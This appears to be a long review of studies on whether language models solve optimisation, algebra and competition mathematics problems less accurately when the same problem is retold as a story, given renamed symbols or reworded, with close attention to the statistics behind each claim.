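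Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models "systematically" solve the textbook versions more accurately, and that language models still depend heavily on their training data. The results for the two kinds of change support these conclusions to different degrees.

When GPT-4o worked from an example, it solved 90 of the 150 textbook colouring problems. It solved 86, 78 and 85 when they were told as the three stories, but only one when the rule was reversed. Reversing the rule therefore accounts for almost all of the drop, as it does for R1 on colouring. When GPT-4o wrote code, however, the stories lowered its score as much as the reversed rule did on colouring, and far more on routing.

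The three standard models, four prompts and three problems give 36 comparisons. The median drop in accuracy is 5.5 points for the stories and about 13 for the reversed rules. The drop is more than 10 points in 8 of the 36 comparisons for the stories and in 22 for the reversed rules.

Many of the story effects are small enough to be due to chance. If a model solves 60% of such problems in general, its score on 150 random instances has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing the versions should be more precise because they share the same instances, but the published tables give only accuracies. To apply McNemar's test to a drop of 2 or 5 points, a reader would need to know how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

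The direction of the effects is better evidence than their size. Accuracy was lower on the stories in 32 of the 36 comparisons. If changing the story were harmless, accuracy should rise about as often as it falls. These results are not independent, because they come from the same instances and nine stories, but it would be surprising if chance alone produced such a lopsided count across three models from different developers.

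The pattern is much weaker on the harder set, where the stories lowered accuracy in only 22 of 36 comparisons. Some models solved so few of the harder textbook problems that their accuracy could not fall much further. Given one solved example, for instance, Llama solved 1% of the colouring problems.

This can't explain the knapsack results. GPT-4o with a worked example solved 14.7% of the harder knapsack problems in textbook form. Its accuracy was 9.5 points higher on average when the problems were told as stories, and 24.6 points higher when the rule was reversed. Duchnowski and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the knapsack problem is purely numerical and that its stories may disguise it less well, but did not test them.

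### What the averages hide

R1's accuracy on knapsack problems varied widely between stories, although the average change from the textbook version was only −0.3 points. R1 solved 62.7% of the problems in the textbook version, 52.0% as lemonade offers, 54.7% as sights in Paris and 80.7% as party decorations. The lemonade and party results differ by almost 29 points on the same 150 instances. When R1 wrote code for routing problems, it solved 92.7% of them as daily tasks but only 50.0% as United Nations seating.

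These differences support the claim that presentation affects even reasoning models. They fit less well with the explanation that textbook wording is easier because it is more familiar, since R1 did better on some stories than on the textbook version.

The effect of reversing the rule also depended on how the problem was told. R1 solved 38.0% of the reversed colouring problems in the textbook version, but 86.7%, 79.3% and 77.3% when they were told as stories about students, exes and taekwondo. GPT-4o with a worked example solved 0.7% of the reversed problems in the textbook version, and 47.3%, 26.7% and 14.0% in the same three stories.

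This is some of the study's best evidence that models recite. The textbook wording may prompt a model to follow the usual colouring rule even when the text states the opposite, whereas there is no standard rule for grouping students. But the stories may also state the reversed rule more clearly. The textbook version states it once, saying that no two "unconnected" nodes may share a colour. The teacher states it twice, first saying that only friends may share a group and then that no group may contain a pair who are not friends.

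To see how often models followed the ordinary rule instead, Duchnowski and colleagues counted the wrong answers to the reversed textbook problems that would have been optimal under that rule. For GPT-4o, these made up 10% of the wrong answers with a worked example and 16% with code, averaged over the three problems. They conclude that the difficulty "goes deeper than misreading a single token".

The average is misleading here too. On knapsack and routing, almost none of the wrong answers would have been optimal under the ordinary rule. On colouring, where reversing the rule hurt performance by far the most, 28.6% of the wrong answers given with a worked example and 46.5% of those given with code would have been optimal under the ordinary rule. A further 10.5% and 12.0%, respectively, obeyed that rule but used more colours than necessary. Some answers may obey it by accident, especially in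 small networks, but models applying the ordinary rule instead of the reversed one could account for a large part of the failures on colouring.

### When a solver does the calculation

With an exact solver, the model no longer has to search through combinations, so a lower score on a story must come from the program it writes or from how it reads the solver's output. GPT-4o's 37.1-point drop on routing is therefore strong evidence that the story interfered with something other than calculation.

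A solver cannot correct a faulty formalisation, because it solves whatever program it receives. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) later tested optimisation programs written by language models. Of the 4,602 programs that reported an optimal solution, 338 returned the wrong value. When GPT-4o wrote programs for the teacher's problem, its final answer kept friends apart but used more groups than necessary in 46.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the textbook version. Given a correct program, the solver would have found the smallest number of groups, so the fault probably lay in the program or in how GPT-4o read the result.

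Other failures are weak evidence of whether the model understood the story. For the taekwondo tournament, 98.7% of GPT-4o's programs did not run, although it solved 56.7% of the same problems when given a worked example. Even without that story, its average drop on colouring problems when writing code would be 38 points.

The formal language also mattered. Duchnowski and colleagues tried a second format, in which the model writes out the variables, constraints and goal directly instead of writing Python. GPT-4o's results on the random instances were as follows:

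| Problem and telling | Python | Direct format |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring, textbook | 56.0% | 42.0% |
| Colouring, students | 26.0% | 38.0% |
| Colouring, parties | 10.0% | 44.7% |
| Colouring, taekwondo | 0.7% | 19.3% |
| Knapsack, textbook | 89.3% | 98.7% |
| Knapsack, lemonade | 84.7% | 99.3% |
| Knapsack, Paris | 76.7% | 99.3% |
| Knapsack, decorations | 84.0% | 100.0% |

In the direct format, GPT-4o did no worse on the knapsack stories than on the textbook version, and it did almost as well on the stories about students and parties as on the textbook colouring problem. It could evidently formalise these stories in at least one of the two formats. Its large drop on colouring in Python therefore reflects the combination of story and programming language rather than a general inability to extract the mathematics from the story.

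Routing stories, by contrast, scored lower than their textbook versions in both formats. In the direct format, though, GPT-4o solved only 16.7% of even the textbook problems, mainly because most of its programs failed to run.

GPT-4o was the only standard model that had difficulty with colouring stories in Python. Llama did 20.7 points better on the stories than on the textbook version, largely because 46.7% of its textbook programs did not run. Qwen3-32B did 5.6 points better on the stories.

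Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, found that the choice of formal language still matters for newer models. They had three models write programs for 100 types of combinatorial problem in Python and in MiniZinc, a language designed for stating constraints, with the same underlying solver. GPT-5.3-Codex solved at most 71.1% of the instances in Python and 54.1% in MiniZinc. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 72.2% and 54.4%. The study did not compare different stories, but it shows that a low score with a solver can reflect poor knowledge of the language as well as poor understanding of the problem.

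### Simple rules as a baseline

Duchnowski and colleagues also compared the models with greedy methods, which build a solution by taking whatever looks best at each step. For colouring, the method starts with the node with the most connections and gives each node the first colour that none of its neighbours has. For knapsack, it uses the value-per-weight rule described earlier. For routing, it goes to the nearest unvisited city. These methods work directly on the numbers, so the story cannot affect them.

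| Problem | Greedy method | GPT-4o, worked example | GPT-4o, code | DeepSeek-R1, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 98.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% |
| Knapsack | 75.3% | 50.0% | 89.3% | 62.7% |
| Routing | 30.7% | 37.3% | 86.0% | 34.7% |

A few lines of ordinary code thus did better than GPT-4o's reasoning on two of the three textbook problems. These low scores matter when comparing stories, because a model without a reliable method for the textbook version has little to apply in a new setting.

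GPT-4o's results on the harder set suggest that it often used a greedy method. With a worked example, it solved 25.0% of the harder colouring, 14.7% of the harder knapsack and 20.7% of the harder routing problems. With code, its accuracy was slightly higher than on the random instances. The worked examples demonstrated a greedy solution, so GPT-4o may have copied the method from them. But with "Let's think step by step" and no example, its accuracy also fell, from 60.7% to 25.0% on colouring and from 48.0% to 18.0% on knapsack.

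Repeatedly asking the model for better solutions did not remove the story effect either. OPRO, a method that calls the model up to 80 times for each problem, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on textbook routing to 100% with five cities and 36% with nine. With nine cities, the stories lowered accuracy by 30.7 points. Across the three problems and two sizes tested, accuracy fell by an average of about 8 points with the stories and 20 with the reversed rules. Each size had only 25 instances, so the individual figures are rough.

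Duchnowski and colleagues did not test people on the same problems, so it is unclear whether people would do equally well on the textbook and everyday versions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites the study as evidence that language models reason poorly on hard optimisation problems across domains, and also notes the lack of a human comparison.

### Recognising and naming the problem

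A model could solve the teacher's problem by recognising it as graph colouring and then using what it knows about graph colouring. R1 often did this. Duchnowski and colleagues searched its chains of thought for the name of the underlying problem or a close equivalent, such as "chromatic number", and found one about 70% of the time. Without code, the rates were:

| Problem | Textbook | Everyday stories | Reversed rule |
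|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Knapsack | 86% | 79% | 56% |
| Routing | 97% | 46% | 51% |

The stories rarely disguised colouring problems, but they disguised routing problems about half the time. They also lowered R1's accuracy most on routing problems, which fits the idea that recognising a problem helps in solving it.

Yet recognition was neither sufficient nor necessary for solving a problem. R1 named graph colouring in every reversed textbook problem and still solved only 38.0% of them. When it wrote code for reversed knapsack problems, it mentioned the knapsack problem in only 17% of cases but solved 98.7%. R1 often remarked that a reversed problem was *not* the textbook problem it resembled, so a mention does not always mean that R1 confused the two.

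If a failure to recognise the problem caused GPT-4o's lower scores, naming the problem should help. Duchnowski and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in which the user says that the problem seems to resemble, for example, the knapsack problem. They report that the gap remained in most cases. But their table compares one story with the hint against an average of three stories without it. Their full results make it possible to compare the same story both ways:

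| Story and method | Gap without hint | Gap with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Students, worked example | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| Students, code | −30.0 | +14.7 |
| Lemonade, worked example | +2.7 | +18.0 |
| Lemonade, code | −4.6 | −0.7 |
| UN seating, worked example | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| UN seating, code | −32.0 | −42.6 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative number means GPT-4o did worse on the story than on the textbook version. With the hint, its accuracy on the teacher's problem with code rose from 26.0% to 62.7%, higher than on the textbook version. This suggests that a large part of the difficulty there was recognising the problem. The lemonade story has an 18-point advantage because GPT-4o's accuracy on the textbook version fell from 50% to 34%, while its accuracy on the story stayed at about 52%.

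UN seating with code was the only story that kept a large gap, and the gap grew. The drop on reversed colouring also remained. With a worked example and the hint, GPT-4o solved none of the reversed textbook problems. The hint may have made these harder, because it directs the model to a problem whose usual rule is wrong here.

### Answers that never came

Every routing answer that R1 completed without code was optimal, in the textbook version and all three stories. Its failures were all unreadable answers, which made up 65.3% of the results for the textbook version and between 73.3% and 80.0% for the stories.

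Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's chains of thought from failed attempts without code. In 93 of them, R1 reached the limit of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before settling on an answer. It tended to list as many possible solutions as it could and to check each intermediate result repeatedly. The 12-point drop on routing stories therefore reflects R1 finishing less often within the limit rather than reasoning its way to more wrong answers. A higher limit might have reduced the gap, or R1 might still have needed more steps for the stories.

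R1's knapsack failures may have the same cause. An empty answer, which packs nothing, is allowed in the ordinary problem but falls short of the minimum weight in the reversed one. R1's failures fit this explanation, since all of them were suboptimal in the ordinary versions and nearly all broke the minimum-weight rule in the reversed versions.

The 100 reviewed failures with code also had mostly technical causes. In 41%, R1 kept writing after giving its answer, which broke the required format. Another 32% came from errors in the Python code, most often a missing bracket. In 20%, R1 copied the problem incorrectly, for example by leaving out or inventing connections in a network. Only these copying errors clearly involve translating the description into a formal problem. The user gets no usable answer in any of these cases, but the failures are weak evidence that R1 recited a solution from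 its training.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the study are now old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and models have improved so much since then that its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Later tests vary the wording of similar problems, but none isolates the effect of the story as cleanly.

*When Words Change the Model* also retold the ten library problems from its memorisation test, plus Sudoku, and had GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 formalise them. Pellegrino and Mauro judged the results by hand. Claude 4 formalised all 11 originals correctly, but the best score on the retold versions was 8 out of 11. Retelling Sudoku as a puzzle about chess queens in different clothes made no difference. All three models failed when a problem about scheduling cars on a production line was retold as the assembly of knapsacks with accessories. They treated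 the number to be produced as one total instead of a separate number for each type, a mistake that none of them made with cars. The test shows that a new story can cause a complete failure, but it has too few problems to show how often this happens.

The closest study to a repeat on 2026 models rewrites the problems much more heavily. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) took 12 hard problems, such as colouring a network with three colours, and paired each with a similar one that has a fast solution, such as colouring it with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem for up to ten rounds, until four other models failed to write a correct program for it. The researchers then tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Average accuracy fell from 61.4% on the original hard problems to 41.9% on their final rewrites, and from 86.0%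 to 56.4% on the easier ones.

These drops are larger than most of the story effects in EHOP, but a new story was only one of 11 kinds of change. Others stated the limits on the input indirectly, added true but irrelevant constraints, or made a hard problem look as if it had an easy shortcut. The rewrites were also deliberately selected to be difficult, and some of the tested models are closely related to the four used to guide the selection. Human reviewers checked 480 rewrites and found that 20 had changed the task or contained an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but the unchecked rewrites probably contain similar errors.

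GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, solved 94.4% of the rewritten versions of the easier problems, so the rewriting can have lowered its score by at most 5.6 points on average. On the hard problems it solved 68.4%, so the effect there could be larger.

In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against a large effect of wording. They generated instances of ten problem types, including knapsack and routing, wrote each one from a fixed template and had a language model turn it into a realistic scenario. They used an exact solver to find the correct values. After testing DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and other models, they concluded that models writing code for a solver struggle mainly to formulate the constraints, rather than to understand the description or cope with a changed goal. With only ten instances per setting, they could easily have missed a story effect of a few points,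 but probably not a drop like GPT-4o's 37 points on routing.

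## Stories, equations and renamed symbols in mathematics problems

Optimisation problems are hard even for a model that has interpreted the story correctly, because it still has to search through many possible answers. But a school algebra problem takes only a few lines of arithmetic once the solver has the right equation. If a model can solve the equation but not the story version, it probably went wrong in turning the story into the equation.

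### From a story to an equation

The bus-and-walk problem that Nath and colleagues use shows what this step involves. George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the whole trip takes six hours. Let *x* be the distance out of town in miles. The solver has to know that time is distance divided by speed, which is nowhere in the text, and has to infer that the walk back covers the same *x* miles. The ride then takes *x*/20 hours and the walk *x*/3 hours, so

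*x*/20 + *x*/3 = 6
*x*(1/20 + 1/3) = 6

In the symbolic form of the problem, the model receives the second equation and only has to find *x*. The "word-equation" form states the same equation in words: some number, multiplied by the sum of 1 divided by 20 and 1 divided by 3, gives 6. Neither form requires knowledge of speeds or trips. If a model solves the word-equation but not the story, it has trouble with the situation the story describes rather than with reading English.

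This example is also flawed because the original question, "How far did he go", could mean the distance out of town or the whole trip, which is twice as far. A model that answers with the length of the whole trip is marked wrong on the story, but it could not make that mistake with the equation.

Nath and colleagues took 85 such problems from a collection that the psychologist Richard Mayer published in 1981. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B under two conditions. In one, the model had to give the final answer with no working. In the other, it had to write only a Python program, which a computer then ran to get the answer.

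Accuracy differed between the story, word-equation and symbolic forms under both conditions, and models often solved a problem in one form but not in another. Nath and colleagues call the rate of these flips "nontrivial" but give no figures, and they describe the gaps in average accuracy as modest. The gaps varied considerably between models. Writing code did not consistently narrow them, and Llama's gap widened when it wrote code.

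The significance tests compare direct answers with code separately for each form, so they do not show whether stories are harder than equations. The difference was significant for stories (p = 0.0003) and symbols (p = 0.004), but not for word-equations. For stories it was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. If there were as many direct answers as code answers, their accuracy differed by at most 7.3 percentage points. Comparing stories with equations would require McNemar's test on the same problems in both forms.

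In the condition without written working, a model has to set up and solve the equation at once, which probably makes the story look harder than it would be in ordinary use. In the code condition, many failures had nothing to do with the mathematical problem. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures came from breaking the required output format, often by adding text to the program. Other models wrote programs that crashed, or that ran and returned a wrong answer.

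Accuracy also fell on what Nath and colleagues call isomorphic versions, but these change the numbers rather than the story. Mayer's problems have been in print for decades, so some models may have memorized the original answers.

Setting up the equation seems to matter more as problems get harder. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) retells problems from the American competition AIME and from MATH, a set of competition problems, as realistic scenarios. Among the wrong answers, formulation errors were more common than errors of calculation, logic or any other kind. Earlier work on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, found that setting up the problem was not the main difficulty. The two results are compatible because a grade-school story contains little more than the numbers and what to do with them.

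Complex grammar can cause models to make mistakes even in easy problems. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) finds that the questions models get wrong tend to have more complex sentences. On one set of school problems, this held for every model, and the difference was significant for three of them. On another set, it held for only two of five models. Rephrasing such questions in a familiar form corrected some wrong answers, but the number corrected overstates the effect of rephrasing because some answers would have changed by chance anyway.

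### Turning stories into textbook problems and back

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tested whether removing the story makes a problem easier for models, using long narrative brainteasers from a puzzle website. They chose the 30 hardest that could be written as competition problems and had OpenAI's o3 rewrite them that way. Six of the rewrites left something out, such as a constraint, and the researchers corrected these by hand. The mathematics was then the same in both versions, so this is one of the few tests that change only how a problem is told, although the competition versions are also shorter.

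o3, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller Llama model trained on R1's output all did slightly better on the rewritten puzzles, though most results stayed the same. Han and colleagues first take the gains as a sign that models interpret mathematical statements better than narrative ones, but they conclude that rewriting "does not reliably boost" accuracy.

The second reading is safer. Even if none of the 30 puzzles changed from right to wrong, at least six would have to change from wrong to right for McNemar's test to give a significant result at the 5% level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are also unreliable on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many observations. The same model, o3, rewrote the puzzles, solved them and graded the solutions,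 so its biases could have affected the result at every stage.

An older test went in the opposite direction and found a larger difference. In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) wrote 25 counting problems in several forms. In the usual textbook wording, one problem asks how many ways three girls can divide nine white pearls. In mathematical language, it is about drawing nine times from an urn with three numbered balls, and in the longer story, three pirates search a captured ship for nine gold bars. GPT-4 solved 94% of the problems in mathematical language, 82% in the textbook wording and 70% as longer stories.

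Only the difference between mathematical language and longer stories was statistically significant. The longer stories also contain irrelevant details. In one, a knight takes one of three roads to a town with a choice of seven horses, then one of five roads to the next. There are 3 × 5 = 15 routes, but GPT-4 also multiplied by the seven horses and answered 105. The pirate story is instead ambiguous, because it does not say whether the gold bars are interchangeable. There are 55 ways to share them out if they are, and 3⁹ = 19,683 if they are not.

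Nikolaiev and colleagues also gave the problems to 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 with experience of mathematics competitions, and analysed the results of the five best in each of five groups. These students solved 63% of the problems in mathematical language and 74% as longer stories. The difference was not significant, but GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, doing better with mathematical language. The longer stories were therefore probably not harder for everyone, and GPT-4's advantage may reflect how much mathematical language was in its training data.

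### New names and symbols

A smaller change keeps the problem's wording and replaces only the names. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The study's closest test to a change of story replaced only the names of people, places, foods or currencies. Accuracy varied between sets but stayed close to its level on the original questions.

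Strange names for mathematical symbols do more harm. PutnamGAP, a dataset by Hao and colleagues, contains 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Each problem has four versions that replace its symbols with different kinds of names: meaningful phrases such as "populationDensity", strings of unrelated words such as "walnutVioletTerrace", misleading terms such as "primeFieldOrder" for an ordinary real number, or random strings such as "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v". A fifth version changes the numbers but keeps the steps of the solution.

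The table gives each model's accuracy on the original problems and the change in percentage points on the other versions. The last row averages the published results for all 18 models.

| Model | Original | Meaningful phrase | Unrelated words | Misleading term | Random string | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.8 | −14.6 |
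| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| Average of 18 | 28.3% | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

Hao and colleagues write that renaming symbols lowers scores by 3 to 5 points on average, but their results give an average of about 2.4 points over the four kinds of renaming. Replacing symbols with meaningful phrases made a significant difference at the 5% level for only 3 of the 18 models, while replacing them with unrelated words did so for 13.

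Memorisation of the exact text probably doesn't explain most of this loss. A meaningful phrase breaks the match with the published problem just as a random string does, but it causes a much smaller loss. When Hao and colleagues sorted the errors, the proportions of each kind, including confusion over symbols, were nearly the same in every version, and faulty logic always accounted for about three-fifths. This suggests that the loss doesn't come from models losing track of a long random string over many lines of algebra either.

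The grading could also account for part of the difference. About three-quarters of the problems ask for a proof, and a language model graded the proofs by comparing them with a reference solution. In a sample checked by volunteers, the grader's precision and recall were above 97%. But its error rate could still be almost as large as the effect of renaming, and strange symbols might make a correct proof harder to grade.

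Hao and colleagues repeated the test on 514 algebra word problems. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.9% with unrelated words as names and to 89.3% with random strings as names. With random strings, 35 answers changed from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, a flip rate of 9.3% and an accuracy gap of 4.3 points. The imbalance is significant (p = 0.002), so the renaming affected accuracy, even on easy problems. The test still changes only the symbols, because the situation in each problem stays the same.

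### New numbers

In PutnamGAP, changing the numbers lowered accuracy about three times as much as renaming symbols as random strings did. The new numbers may have made the problems harder, for example by removing a convenient cancellation, or they may have stopped models from using remembered answers. The data cannot separate these explanations.

The same uncertainty affects the best-known result of *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell further, and varied more, when they changed the numbers than when they changed the names. In the main version, which changes both, most models did worse than on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

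Mirzadeh and colleagues base part of their argument on how much the scores varied. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. The researchers find it interesting that the scores vary at all, because every set requires the same reasoning steps. But if a model solves 80% of such questions in general, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of up to 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets could differ by about 18 points through chance alone. The range would be narrower if some questions were much harder than others, but 12 or 15 points is not surprising.

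*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses *GSM-Symbolic* to argue that such studies need confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did a fuller check, rerunning 20 of the 25 models and using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20.

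They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and accounting for their size removed the significant difference in four of the eight cases. Five of the eight models also showed no significant difference with any of four other prompts, two of which asked for code.

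This criticism weakens the original conclusion but does not show that the models were robust. With only 100 original questions, a significance test can easily miss a real drop of a few points. If there were no effect, about 1 model in 20 would show a significant change by chance, and Długosz and colleagues found 8. So some models probably did worse on the new questions, partly because the numbers were larger.

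### Words that suggest an answer

Some wording suggests a particular answer. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) uses a dataset called MathComp, in which a model has to decide whether Person B's total is more than, less than or equal to Person A's. In a made-up example, A buys three tickets at £8 each and B buys four at £5 each, so B spends less. The prompt may also ask whether Person A spent more, or remark that Person A often spends more. Shafiei and colleagues wrote 300 comparisons with 14 prompts for each, and tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the GPT, Claude and Qwen families.

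They measured errors by direction. The rate of errors towards "more", for instance, is how often a model answers "more" when that is the wrong answer. When the models answered in one word, these rates were high even with neutral wording, from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Models rarely answered "equal" by mistake with neutral wording, but when the prompt contained "equal", the rate of this error reached 94% for one model.

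Shafiei and colleagues conclude that a comparative word reliably pulls answers towards itself. Their detailed results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not fit this well. The table shows its rate of errors towards "more", depending on where the extra sentence stood:

| Wording | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Question with "more" | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Remark with "more" | 28.2% | 24.9% |
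| Question with "less" | 23.9% | 31.5% |
| Remark with "less" | 51.2% | 58.2% |

Sonnet wrongly answered "more" most often after a remark containing "less". One explanation is that the meaning of the remark misled it, rather than that it repeated a word. If Person A often spends less, Person B probably spends more, and the answer is about Person B.

Sonnet's error rate also changed when Shafiei and colleagues described Person B by race or gender. Errors towards "more" rose from 20% to between 35% and 44% when the closing question used "more", and fell from 46% to between 32% and 42% when the closing wording was neutral.

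Most error rates fell below 30% when the models wrote out a chain of thought. When the models had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed format, some solved the problem correctly but gave the wrong label. For example, if B spent more and the prompt emphasised "less", a model might conclude that A spent less than B and enter "less" as its answer. Some errors on MathComp are therefore not mathematical. MathComp tests the wording of the question, and none of its comparisons changes only the story.

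An irrelevant fact can mislead a model in the same way as Sonnet's remark. In another part of *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence to each problem that sounds relevant but does not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points on such questions, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

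*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the added sentences were irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released these questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 again did much worse on them. But many of the additions could reasonably change the answer. For example, one was a note that officials later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the 117 questions whose additions GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

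The selection was strict and may have favoured additions that are easy to ignore. A second model kept about three times as many questions, and its choices often differed from the first model's, but the drop on its selection was also indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguous additions are therefore a good explanation for most of the drop in the newer test. They are a less certain explanation for the drop in the original test, because the kiwi question has only one sensible answer.

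### When nearly every answer is right

Recent models make few mistakes on ordinary word problems. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, reviewed 213 studies and then ran their own test. They sent 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and judged the answers by hand. The three strongest models gave the following shares of acceptable answers:

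| Problems | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| GSM8K | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Mathematics education | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Classic problems that need sense about the situation | 71.8% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Strohmaier and colleagues summarise the first three rows as about 98%. The SVAMP scores are lower mainly because some of the problems are flawed. Nine of the 100 sampled had no sensible answer, for example because information was missing. o3 correctly answered all 213 problems in the whole test that were standard and had a clear answer.

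Strohmaier and colleagues tested the effect of cover stories directly. They took 20 problems from PISA, the international school survey, and wrote a new version of each with the same mathematics in a different setting, because the published problems might have been in the training data. o3 solved every problem in both sets, whereas 15-year-olds in the survey had solved 41% of the PISA problems on average. Changing the setting made no difference to o3's accuracy on problems at this level.

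In the classic problems, the story is meant to affect the answer. Four 2.5-metre planks can be sawn into only eight one-metre planks, because two half-metre pieces do not make a one-metre plank, but four 2.5-litre containers fill ten one-litre bottles. The numbers are the same, but the problems are not isomorphic, so a model that ignores the setting will get one of them wrong. Some of the classic problems have no answer, such as finding the age of a captain with 26 sheep and 10 goats on board.

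Strohmaier and colleagues conclude from these results, and from the way models generate text, that models do not make sense of word problems. This conclusion is too strong for models that handle four-fifths of the classic problems acceptably. However, some of the classic problems are famous, so a model may have learned the trick from its training data. The set also has only 39 problems, and they did not test students on it.

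Scores near 100% on the ordinary problems limit how large a story effect can be. A flip requires a wrong answer in one of the two versions, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. If a model solves 98% of the textbook versions and 96% of the stories, at most 6% of the problems can flip.

Small differences are also hard to detect. Suppose that, in this example, 3% of the problems change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. A researcher would need almost 800 problems to have an 80% chance of a significant result in McNemar's test. With 100 problems, the researcher would expect three changes from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, a difference that chance alone would often produce.

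A small drop in accuracy can still mean a large increase in errors. A 2-point drop from 98% to 96% doubles the errors, while the same drop from 50% to 48% raises them by only 4%. Długosz and colleagues use the odds of a correct answer, which show the change more clearly, falling from 49 to 1 at 98% to 24 to 1 at 96%. But when a model makes only two errors in 100 problems, a couple of faulty questions can double the count. The nine unanswerable problems in the SVAMP sample would affect accuracy more than any story effect of this size.

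Differences are easier to see on harder problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Putnam problems fell by about 5 points when random strings replaced the symbols, a drop that would be hard to detect on a test where it scored 98%. Comparisons between models should also account for their original scores. Claude Opus 4 lost about 5 points too, but this was 19% of the problems it could originally solve, compared with 7% for Gemini.

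The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2, tested by Nath and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.6, tested in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. Later models are more capable than both, so a story effect in current models would be easier to find with competition or research problems than with grade-school ones.

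## When background knowledge helps, misleads or is removed

A story also lets the solver use what it already knows about the subject. Logic and common knowledge both complete "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" with "smaller than seas". The same logic completes "If puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are" with "smaller than puddles", which is false in the real world. In "If blems are bigger than torps, then torps are", the solver has only logic to rely on, because "blems" and "torps" are made-up words.

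A solver that reasons formally should find a problem equally easy whether background knowledge helps, misleads or is removed. Psychologists use the term content effect for a change in reasoning caused by how believable or familiar the subject matter is.

### Believable conclusions

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2, as well as human volunteers. Both models and people were usually right on sentences like those about seas and puddles, and the content made no significant difference to their accuracy.

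The content mattered more with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Suppose that all students read and some readers write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, far fewer people accept that some students are professors, although the argument has the same form.

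All five models judged syllogisms more accurately when the valid ones had believable conclusions and the invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. This was mainly because they tended to call any argument valid if its conclusion was believable. The models showed no better logic when nonsense words replaced the content, and GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, then strongly tended to answer "valid" whatever the argument.

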